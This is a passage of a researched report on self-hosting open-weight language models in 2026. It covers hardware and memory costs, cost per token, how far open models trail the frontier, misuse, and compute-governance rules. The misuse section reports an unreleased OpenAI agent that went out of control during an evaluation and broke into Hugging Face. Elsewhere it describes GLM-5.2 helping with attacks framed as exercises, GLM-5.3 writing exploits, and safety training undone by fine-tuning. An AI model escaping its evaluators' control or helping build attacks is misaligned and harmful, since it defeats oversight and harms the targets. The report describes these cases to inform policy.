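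Apple brought the larger memory sizes back with the M5 Ultra, at much higher prices. With the faster version of the chip, which the 512 GB option requires, the Mac Studio costs $6,799 with 96 GB, $10,799 with 256 GB and $22,299 with 512 GB. Apple announced the 512 GB price on 28 October, according to *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026). The upgrade to 512 GB costs 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as it did in 2025. TechRadar cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that memory costs rose by roughly 350% in a year. By that estimate, Apple's increase is no steeper than the market's, but Apple doesn't publish its component costs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price is profit.

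Memory beyond 256 GB costs $45 per gigabyte, compared with $25 for the step from 96 to 256 GB. Two 256 GB machines therefore cost $701 less than one with 512 GB (Udinmwen, 2026, *Apple charges over 100% more to double Mac Studio M5 Ultra memory*). For Muse Spark Open, a cluster of four 256 GB machines costs $43,196 and is faster than a cluster of two 512 GB machines, which costs $44,598.

### Forecasts for 2027

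Most forecasters expect prices to keep rising in 2027, but slowly. TrendForce estimates increases of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two, as reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these would raise prices by 8 to 31% over the year. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

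A week later, TrendForce became a little more cautious. Some cloud companies had begun to cut orders for server memory, although others quickly took up the supply, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). TrendForce now thinks contract prices may stay flat in the second half of 2027 and start falling in early 2028, as すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports.

The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell is more optimistic and expects the shortage to ease significantly in 2027 as new factories open (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). Some industry sources are more pessimistic and expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). TrendForce expects total output to grow in 2027, so Han's sources probably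 mean the supply left over for buyers without long-term contracts. Home users are among those buyers and could keep paying more after contract prices level off.

### The cost of a token

A provider charges by the token, while an owner pays for a machine whether or not it is working. To compare the two, the owner has to spread all the costs over the tokens that the machine produces in its lifetime:

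cost per million tokens = (hardware + electricity + labour) / millions of tokens produced

tokens produced = tokens per second × seconds in the machine's life × utilization

Utilization here is the share of time the machine spends generating text. If the four 256 GB Macs that run Muse Spark Open at 36 tokens per second lasted three years (94.6 million seconds) and never stopped, they would produce 3,406 million tokens, and the hardware would cost $43,196 / 3,406 = $12.68 per million tokens. At 10% utilization, or 2.4 hours a day, it would cost $127 per million.

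Electricity adds little to the cost. Apple measured a peak of about 300 W for one M5 Ultra machine, so four should draw at most about 1,200 W. At $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for US businesses, that comes to $1.11 per million tokens. The table excludes the power the Macs use while idle. Labour is harder to estimate. The table assumes one hour a week at $50, which is modest for a cluster of four machines.

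| Cost per million output tokens | One request, nonstop | One request, 10% of the time | Eight requests, nonstop | Eight requests, 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $12.68 | $126.83 | $2.69 | $26.86 |
| Electricity | $1.11 | $1.11 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Labour | $2.29 | $22.90 | $0.48 | $4.85 |
| Total | $16.08 | $150.84 | $3.41 | $31.95 |

The columns for eight requests assume an estimated total of 170 tokens per second. To generate one token for a single request, the Macs read 34 GB of shared weights and 14 GB of experts. Eight requests use mostly different experts, with a little overlap, so each step reads about 101 GB of experts but the shared weights only once. The step takes almost twice as long and produces eight tokens. Actual software may be slower. On an M5 Max laptop, running eight requests at once on a dense model raised total output only 2.5 times. With that gain,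 the hardware would cost about $5 per million tokens instead of $2.69.

Hosted services are cheaper than self-hosting in all but one of these columns. The day after Meta released the model, five providers charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Someone who used the Macs 10% of the time, for one request at a time, would get 341 million tokens in three years. A provider would charge less than $1,500 for those tokens.

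Including the text that the model reads makes the comparison fairer to the Macs. Suppose an agent reads 20 new tokens for each one it writes, and the Macs process prompts at 1,000 tokens per second (an assumption, since Apple published no such figure for the cluster). Producing a million output tokens then takes 13 hours and costs about $24 in hardware and electricity, or $28 with labour. A provider would charge $29.25 for the same tokens. An owner who kept the machines busy day and night could break even while serving one request at a time, but at 10% utilization the hardware alone would cost over seven times as much as the provider charges.

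Companies may find the labour estimate far too low. *Before Bringing Models In-House, Calculate Three Ledgers First*, a blog post that compiles figures from other sources, puts the full cost of self-hosting at three to five times the hardware bill. At that ratio, the first column of the table would be $38 to $63. The post also explains why high utilization is hard to reach when people are waiting for answers. In a test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, going from 1 to 100 simultaneous requests raised throughput 20-fold but increased the wait for the first token from 45 to 740 milliseconds. Overnight jobs can use a machine fully because the delay doesn't matter.

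### Small models on gaming cards

In January 2026, Knoop and Holtmann reported a much more favourable result. They studied whether small companies could replace cloud services with gaming cards. They rented Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti and 5090, singly and in pairs, and tested four models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The 79 configurations varied by model, precision, prompt length and number of simultaneous requests.

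Serving many requests at once greatly increased throughput. With short prompts, one RTX 5090 running the 4-bit Qwen3 8B produced 2,677 tokens per second for 32 simultaneous requests and 6,894 for 128. At 128 requests, each still got about 54 tokens per second, and the first token arrived in under 0.2 seconds. Longer prompts greatly reduced the total, to 411 tokens per second with 8,192-token prompts and eight requests, and to 94 with 32,768-token prompts and four requests.

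Knoop and Holtmann calculate how long a card takes to pay for itself:

days to break even = hardware price / (tokens per day × (cloud price − own running cost))

At 30 million tokens a day, they found that the hardware paid for itself in 15 to 118 days compared with using GPT-5 mini, a mid-priced OpenAI model. Against the cheaper GPT-5 nano, though, their own figures give 73 to 585 days. The last row of the table adds a comparison with a hosted open-weight model the same size as Qwen3 8B, at the November price in overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026). All prices assume equal amounts of input and output.

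| Cloud model | Price per million tokens | RTX 5060 Ti, $500 | RTX 5090, $2,000 | Two RTX 5090s, $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $1.13 | 15 days | 59 days | 118 days |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.23 | 73 days | 292 days | 585 days |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hosted | $0.03 | about 600 days | about 2,300 days | about 4,800 days |

Llama 3.1 8B is older and weaker than Qwen3 8B, so the last row is somewhat biased against the cards. It still suggests that much of the saving comes from switching to a small open model, which a customer can also do without buying hardware. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, finds a similar gap across the market, with closed models typically costing 5.6 times as much as open ones.

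The claim that running costs are 40 to 200 times lower than those of budget services covers only electricity for short prompts. Knoop and Holtmann estimate that hardware adds $0.01 to $0.05 per million tokens over two years, for a total of $0.02 to $0.09. That is still 3 to 11 times cheaper than GPT-5 nano. They used the cards' list prices, which buyers in December would probably struggle to find.

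The assumption of equal input and output also makes the cards look more economical, because providers charge much less for input than for output. In the study's own tests of document search, prompts had at least 8,192 tokens and answers had at most 512. At that 16-to-1 ratio, 30 million tokens a day would cost about $2.10 with GPT-5 nano, rather than the study's $6.84, and an RTX 5090 would take more than two and a half years to pay for itself.

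The cards and the Macs give such different results mainly because they run models of different sizes. An RTX 5090 costs less than a twentieth of the price of the four Macs, and with a small model it can serve 128 people while the Macs serve one. Thirty million tokens a day is a lot for a small company, at 600,000 for each of 50 employees. At 1 million a day, an RTX 5090 would take 24 years to pay for itself compared with paying for GPT-5 nano.

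Model size affects cost even for a single user. Muse Glimmer, a newer model with 30 billion parameters, averaged 233 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 in Meta's tests with speculative decoding. At the card's list price, three years of use at 10% utilization would cost $0.91 per million tokens for the card and at most $0.08 for electricity. The cheapest provider charged $1.10 per million output tokens on 2 December, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Glimmer 30B API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Someone who already owns the rest of the computer would therefore roughly break even, and someone who bought the card for games would save money.

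### Changes in hosted prices

Whether buying hardware saves money also depends on what providers charge over the next three years, and some of their prices have fallen sharply. Between 22 August and 19 November 2026, the listed price of Qwen 3.8 27B on OpenRouter fell from $0.45 to $0.06 for input and from $3.20 to $2.20 for output. GLM 5.3, a larger open-weight model, fell from $1.40 to $0.07 for input and from $4.40 to $1.40 for output.

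These cuts are not typical, however. overfeed.news compared the prices of 249 models at the start and end of the period and found that 188 cost the same, 38 cost more and 23 cost less. The price of gpt-oss-120b rose from $0.03 to $0.15 for input and from $0.17 to $0.60 for output. The Stochastic Parrot finds no clear trend over three and a half years in the prices of newly released models, open or closed. Customers have gained mainly because new models do more for the same money. Owners also gain when a new model fits on their machine, as Qwen 3.8 27B does on cards from 2020.

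The resale value of the hardware is uncertain too. If the four Macs sold for half their price after three years, the hardware cost in the worked case would halve. But a buyer in December 2026 pays close to the peak price for memory, and would sell almost two years after TrendForce expects prices to start falling.

Renting hardware before buying it reduces the risk of a bad purchase. According to the blog post on in-house models, Zach Mueller, who works at the cloud company Lambda, advises running the chosen model on rented processors for two or three weeks and counting the tokens used. Mueller also keeps a rack of graphics cards at home, which he no longer tries to justify financially because he values it for the skills he gains from it.

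### Reasons other than cost

Many self-hosters want to keep their data private rather than save money. A clinic or law firm, for example, may be unable to send its files to another company. Others have a cheaper option, which is a contract in which a large provider promises not to keep their data. Such a contract can satisfy an auditor, but the customer still has to trust the provider, which isn't necessary with a machine on the premises.

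Reliability is a weaker argument for self-hosting than it seems. The day after Muse Spark Open came out, ModelIndex.ai recorded uptimes of 86 to 94% at three of the model's five providers and 100% at the other two. By December, all of Muse Glimmer's providers were above 99.8%. A customer can switch providers in minutes, while the owner of four linked Macs has to fix a crash in person. Self-hosting is more reliable where the internet connection is poor, or for someone who fears that every provider might close their account at once.

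Owners also know exactly what they are running, whereas only two of the five providers of Muse Spark Open stated the precision of the weights, and both used 4 bits. Hosted prices are hard to predict. Between late August and mid-November, the listed input price of Kimi K3 on OpenRouter ranged from $0.16 to $3.00 per million tokens. An owner's costs are mostly fixed on the day of purchase, which some organizations value more than a lower average cost.

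Control matters most to people whose requests providers would refuse. The hosted price is irrelevant to them, and they would pay $43,196 for four Macs to run Muse Spark Open on their own premises. Higher memory prices have more than doubled that cost since 2025, when two 512 GB M3 Ultras with the same total memory cost $18,998.

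## 2026: Who can run which models, and how far they trail the frontier

Someone who buys four Macs to escape a provider's control still gets a weaker model than the best closed ones. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the number of months since a frontier model first reached the same score. The lag depends on the user's hardware and on which tests are used.

### One gaming card or one laptop

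In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch considered models with up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It drew one trend line through the best scores of these models and another through the best scores overall, then averaged the distance between the lines. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two sets of hard exam questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

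Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the lag on benchmarks. The longer lag in the votes is consistent with this. Also, most of the scores probably come from unquantized models, while the card would have to run them at 4 bits.

Epoch's memory estimate errs in the other direction because it allows about 7 GB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text, which suits an older design. Qwen 3.8 27B needs about 0.5 GB for the same text. With a cache that small, an RTX 5090 could hold a model with over 50 billion parameters.

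In May 2026, a community article on Hugging Face tracked the best open-weight models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory had stayed at 128 GB for two years. For each of five dates, the author picked the highest-scoring model that fit in this memory and generated at least 5 tokens per second. The score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 for Llama 3 70B in May 2024 to 47 for DeepSeek V4 Flash in May 2026. The author calls this a doubling every 10.7 months, but the index has no natural unit, so a score of 47 doesn't mean 4.7 times the ability of a score of 10.

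The 47 is also the full-precision model's score, while the laptop runs antirez's 2-bit version. The author estimates that 4-bit versions lose 1 to 3 points and the 2-bit version slightly more. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 46 and takes only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it may well have been the better model on that laptop, in which case most of the 128 GB did not improve quality.

The scores between the first and last dates are less reliable. The score drops from 16 to 14 in the five months to March 2025, although the earlier model still ran on the same laptop. The author also left out the first small reasoning models. In Epoch's data, which use an older version of the index, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 48 in March 2025, compared with 26 for a Qwen model of the same size from the previous September. Training models to reason probably explains much of the jump from 14 to 33 later in 2025, which the article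 attributes to sparse models.

The Hugging Face article measures progress but not the lag behind the frontier. That lag can be estimated for different kinds of hardware from scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each open-weight model, the table gives the most recent frontier model whose score it equalled or beat.

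| Open-weight model | Hardware | Score | Frontier model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, April 2026 | one gaming card | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 12 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 update | 256 GB Mac, or a 128 GB laptop at 2 bits | 154.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 update | eight rented H200s | 155.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 8 months |
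| Kimi K3, July 2026 | eight rented B300s | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5 months |

These lags are rough estimates. Given Epoch's margin of error, the Qwen model's lag alone could be anywhere from 10 to 19 months, and the scores are again for models at or near full precision. Still, more hardware clearly lets people run models that trail the frontier by less. Surprisingly, V4 Flash trails by about as little as the much larger V4 Pro, even though a single desktop computer can run it at its original precision.

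The lag for models that run on the card may have shrunk since April. Qwen 3.8 27B reportedly beats Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best closed models of February, on a single public benchmark. That would mean a lag of about half a year, but the score may reflect tuning for the benchmark.

### The best open-weight models of any size

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier, whatever hardware they need, range from three to ten months. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it found the latest frontier model that the best open model could plausibly have matched, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model must score higher, rather than plausibly tie, the lag rises to six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag of 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index for GLM-5.2, which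 the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

The measured lag is longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar contrast between public and unpublished tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75.3 on a public programming test, not far behind the 81.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2.

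CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as a self-hoster would, by downloading the weights and running an 8-bit version on cloud processors. Earlier in the year, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

The gap is largest on long agent tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for one step or lost track of the plan.

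In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models sold to the public had finished it six or seven times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is more favourable. It describes K3 as much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, and notes that K3 solved tasks from a set that every publicly tested model had failed at the end of 2025.

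Users comparing short pieces of work saw little of this gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when K3 came out, it ranked above the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI for web page design on Arena, the successor to LM Arena. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) suggests that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalize less well to unfamiliar work. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the private tests also support his suggestion.

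Another possible cause is distillation. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds the cybersecurity results consistent with this. A model trained to imitate another's answers might do well on familiar questions but do worse when it has to recover from its own mistakes.

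The newest measurements put the lag at a little over half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September on a test of whether models understand photographs of half-built furniture. It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

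These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones that outsiders can test. Companies sometimes keep their strongest models private, so the gap to the best existing models is larger.

### What each kind of user can run

The table combines speeds and prices from earlier sections. Prices are for late 2026, except the card's list price. "Requests at once" is the number of conversations or agents a machine can work on at the same time.

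| User | Hardware | Rough budget | Best model | Speed of each request | Requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop owner | 128 GB MacBook Pro | several thousand dollars | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2-bit | 27 tokens/s | 1 |
| Gamer | PC with an RTX 5090 | $2,000 for the card | Qwen 3.8 27B, 4-bit | at most 101 tokens/s | about 5 |
| Enthusiast | 256 GB Mac Studio | $10,799 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4-bit | about 35 tokens/s or more | 1 |
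| Small organization | four 256 GB Mac Studios | $43,196 | Muse Spark Open, 4-bit | 36 tokens/s | 1 |
| Renter | eight B300s | $2,083 a day | Kimi K3 | 38 tokens/s | 16 |
| Large company or state | 1,000 servers with eight B300s each | about $2 million a day | Kimi K3, or a closed model of its own | 38 tokens/s | 16,000 |

The laptop and the Macs are listed at 1 because people measured their speed with one request at a time. These machines can handle several requests at once, but each then runs more slowly. The gamer's figure is an estimate based on memory capacity, assuming 32,768 tokens of context per request. The last row multiplies the figures for the renter's server by a thousand, though a large buyer would probably pay less per processor.

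Someone who rents hardware can run the same open-weight model as a state, at the same speed, for a few thousand dollars. The state's advantage is that it can run a thousand times as many requests. This hardly matters for writing a single letter or program, because one copy of the model is enough.

Being able to run many copies of a model at once matters a great deal for long tasks that often fail. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attack. At the speeds and mix of reading and writing assumed in the previous section's agent cost estimate, the four Macs would need about 63 hours to use them all, whereas AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the attack. If the model succeeded once in ten attempts, making ten in a row on the Macs would take about 26 days. With enough servers, all ten could run at once. Reusing the KV cache would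 shorten these times but wouldn't change the ratio between one copy and many.

One slow copy of a model can do only a small part of high-volume work, such as checking every file of a large program for bugs or talking with thousands of people.

### Everyday questions

Many questions don't need a frontier model. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested more than twenty models with up to 20 billion active parameters on about a million questions, nearly half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71% successfully, averaged over four sets of questions, compared with 23% for the best local model of 2023. The average rises to 88.7% if a question counts as answered when any of the local models succeeded.

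The 71% figure is the better guide to what the owner of a 128 GB laptop would get. To reach 88.7%, they would have to know in advance which model will succeed on each question. With so many models, one may also be right by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions. This may be why the local models together beat a smaller group of cloud models on three of the four sets.

The standard for the ChatGPT prompts was also modest. A language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The main results cover single questions without follow-up, so they don't contradict the longer lags on agent tasks.

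"Intelligence per Watt", by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, reports that accuracy divided by power use improved 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. Data-centre processors still achieved at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local ones running the same models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that using local models where they are good enough, and the cloud otherwise, would cut energy use and cost by 60 to 80%.

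### Actual use, misuse and defence

Reliable counts of self-hosters are hard to find. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people run a model. Internet scans, such as the one by the security firms SentinelLABS and Censys in early 2026, find only servers that strangers can reach. They miss computers behind home routers or company firewalls, so their counts are a minimum.

Companies are not much easier to count. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China spent seven months investigating companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. The committees want to reduce reliance on Chinese models, but open-weight models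 from any country are hard to track for the same reason.

Their report also describes a serious case of misuse. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This doesn't prove that self-hosting mattered, since an attacker can also use DeepSeek's models through a hosted service. Self-hosting does, however, remove the chance that a provider will notice the misuse and close the account.

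The built-in safeguards in Z.ai's models add little protection, even before anyone removes them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help build an attack when the request was framed as a technical exercise. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. At that price, the model's ability limits an attacker more than the hardware does.

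AISI points out that the lag gives defenders some months in which they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 intrusion because closed models refused to help. According to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI agent that had gone out of control during an evaluation. No outside party controls how an open-weight model is used, which makes it useful to both attackers and defenders, and using GLM-5.2 let the staff keep the evidence in-house.

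## 2026: Whether compute governance can reach self-hosted models

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for it in 2024. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports their argument that computing power suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is extremely concentrated. A frontier training run is detectable because it needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict who gets the chips, and regulators can count the operations. Nvidia designs nearly all of these chips, and TSMC makes them.

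Little of this applies to someone who runs a finished model at home. The four Macs that run Muse Spark Open draw at most about 1,200 W, or 29 kWh a day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training BLOOM in 2022 took about 3,600 kWh a day. Apple sells the Macs to anyone who can pay. The Macs' operations can be counted, but generating text nonstop for three years would take only about 3 × 10²⁰ of them, far below the main European threshold for training of 10²⁵.

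Rising efficiency weakens this kind of regulation further, though not evenly. In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown described two effects of improving chips and software. More people can afford any given level of performance, and everyone gets more performance for the same money. The second effect lets the largest investors reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

By 2025, developers had begun to improve results by having models compute for longer before answering, instead of only training larger ones. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that year that if users have to pay for much of this extra computing, published weights matter less, because few people can afford to run them at full strength. But rules that count training operations then miss part of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests that repeated attempts at each answer might reduce the training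 needed for a given capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴.

### What each rule would reach

The table shows how seven kinds of rule, some existing and some proposed, apply to four of the users from the previous section.

| Rule | Owner of one PC or Mac | Owner of four linked Macs | Renter of eight B300s | Operator of 1,000 such servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | no | no | no | only if it trains models |
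| Chip export controls | rarely | rarely | rarely | yes, if Chinese |
| Cluster registration | no | no | yes, through the server's owner | yes |
| Identity checks on renters | no | no | yes | only if it rents |
| Controls built into chips | no | no | on future chips | on future chips |
| Duties on hosts and model hubs | makes downloads harder | makes downloads harder | yes, the host could refuse | only if it relies on a host |
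| Limits on release | future models only | future models only | future models only | future models only |

Training-compute thresholds apply to developers. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate its safety. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Ansari compared European, American and British schemes and found that none imposes any duty for running a model.

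Fine-tuning at home also stays far below these limits. Training Qwen 3.8 27B on 10 million tokens with LoRA takes roughly a six-millionth of the operations in the European threshold. Removing safeguards can take much less computation. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for under $0.20, so the weakness is not limited to open weights. Providers can monitor their services for such jobs, but not what people run on home computers. EU guidelines make people who modify a model responsible for it only if the change is significant, and Gomes argues that the most dangerous changes are too small to qualify.

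### Registering clusters

In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a developer could train a banned model across many sites that are each below the registration threshold.

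Rahman studies DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Network delay severely limits volunteer networks that run a model for one user, but it hardly matters for DiLoCo because the sites exchange data so seldom. In Rahman's simulations, training over ordinary 100 Mbit/s connections costs about three times as much as in one data centre. A developer could pass the European threshold with about $31 million of unregistered hardware and the Californian one with $3.8 billion.

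The second figure is much less certain than the first. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the European threshold. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, but the larger scenarios involve thousands of sites. Staff at any of these sites could report the project, so Rahman recommends paying whistleblowers. He also recommends a chip registry and short-notice inspections.

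Rahman also recommends a second registration threshold of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used on data-centre processors. This equals the memory of 16 H100s. The threshold would stop developers from choosing older chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10²⁵ operations by about half.

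Both thresholds are meant for training, but they would also cover some people who only run models. In the computing column, the figures for the Macs use Apple's measured prefill speeds, and those for the other machines use rated speeds.

| Hardware | Largest model from earlier sections | Computing power, in H100s | HBM | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with an RTX 5090 | Qwen 3.8 27B, 4-bit | about 0.2 | none | no |
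| Four M5 Ultra Macs, 512 GB each | Kimi K3, if someone writes the software | about 0.5 | none | no |
| 8 H200s | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 | 1,128 GB | no |
| 16 H200s | Kimi K3 | 16 | 2,256 GB | yes, because of memory |
| 8 B300s | Kimi K3 | about 18 | 2,304 GB | yes |
| 32 H100s | Kimi K3 | 32 | 2,560 GB | yes |

The memory threshold happens to fall between the two largest Chinese models. K3's published weights take 1,561 GB, so any server that keeps them all in HBM must be registered. V4-Pro takes 864 GB and fits on a server that doesn't need to be registered. A 2-bit version of K3 would also fit on that server.

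Neither test covers Macs, because their unified memory is not HBM and it would take about 130 M5 Ultra machines to match the computing power of 16 H100s. Gaming graphics cards don't use HBM either. Rahman included this exemption deliberately, to spare workstations and machines that render films, and it makes sense for training, where slow arithmetic is a severe handicap. But a single user running a sparse model mostly needs memory, and the type matters less.

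Rahman probably underestimates how many ordinary customers the rule would affect. The paper lists standard eight-processor servers with 640 GB as exempt, which is right for H100s, but a server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB. In most cases the data centre would presumably register the server. The register would then record the server and its owner, but not which model a customer runs on it.

### Export controls and checks on renters

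The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions have limited Chinese companies' computing power but have not stopped DeepSeek from releasing competitive models, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Some chips reach China despite the restrictions. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months before the US Department of Justice broke it up.

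Another route is to use chips in a third country over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. BIS (2026), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, says the rule brings remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

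That limit is high for anyone who only wants to run a model, since it would allow 23 copies of K3 on 32 H100s each. Such rules affect self-hosters outside China mainly through the supply of new models, because Chinese developers who get fewer chips may publish weaker weights. The rule also formally removed a January 2025 control on exporting model weights. The government had already said it would not enforce that control, which exempted published weights anyway.

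Rented machines are easier to regulate because the host already has the customer's payment details. An executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. In the paper on hardware, Ansari rates such checks feasible in the near term but warns that a customer can spread work over several providers or countries. Egan and Heim have proposed a privacy-preserving version, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning near a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

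Training a large model takes far more chip-hours than running one, so a threshold set to detect training would miss people using a dangerous model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s for at least 54 days, or more than 21 million chip-hours. Running K3 on eight B300s for a year takes about 70,000. A threshold low enough to flag a customer doing this would also flag a great many ordinary businesses.

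### Controls in chips and at hosts

Future chips could enforce rules themselves. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations for debugging. Petrie has proposed adding thousands of small security blocks to each chip that would stop the chip when a licence runs out, and Ansari calculates that the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. A related design, FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip.

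None of this exists as a working product. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the leading chip companies had begun in December 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older hardware would keep working without the controls, and even the RTX 3090 from 2020 runs Qwen 3.8 27B. The proposals also concern data-centre chips, not gaming cards or Macs.

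Gomes suggests three initial rules for such chips. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie each copy of a frontier model to approved hardware, and report to an authority at regular intervals. Tying copies to hardware would help only with models that developers release in a protected form. Nothing in the published K3 files prevents them from running on an ordinary chip.

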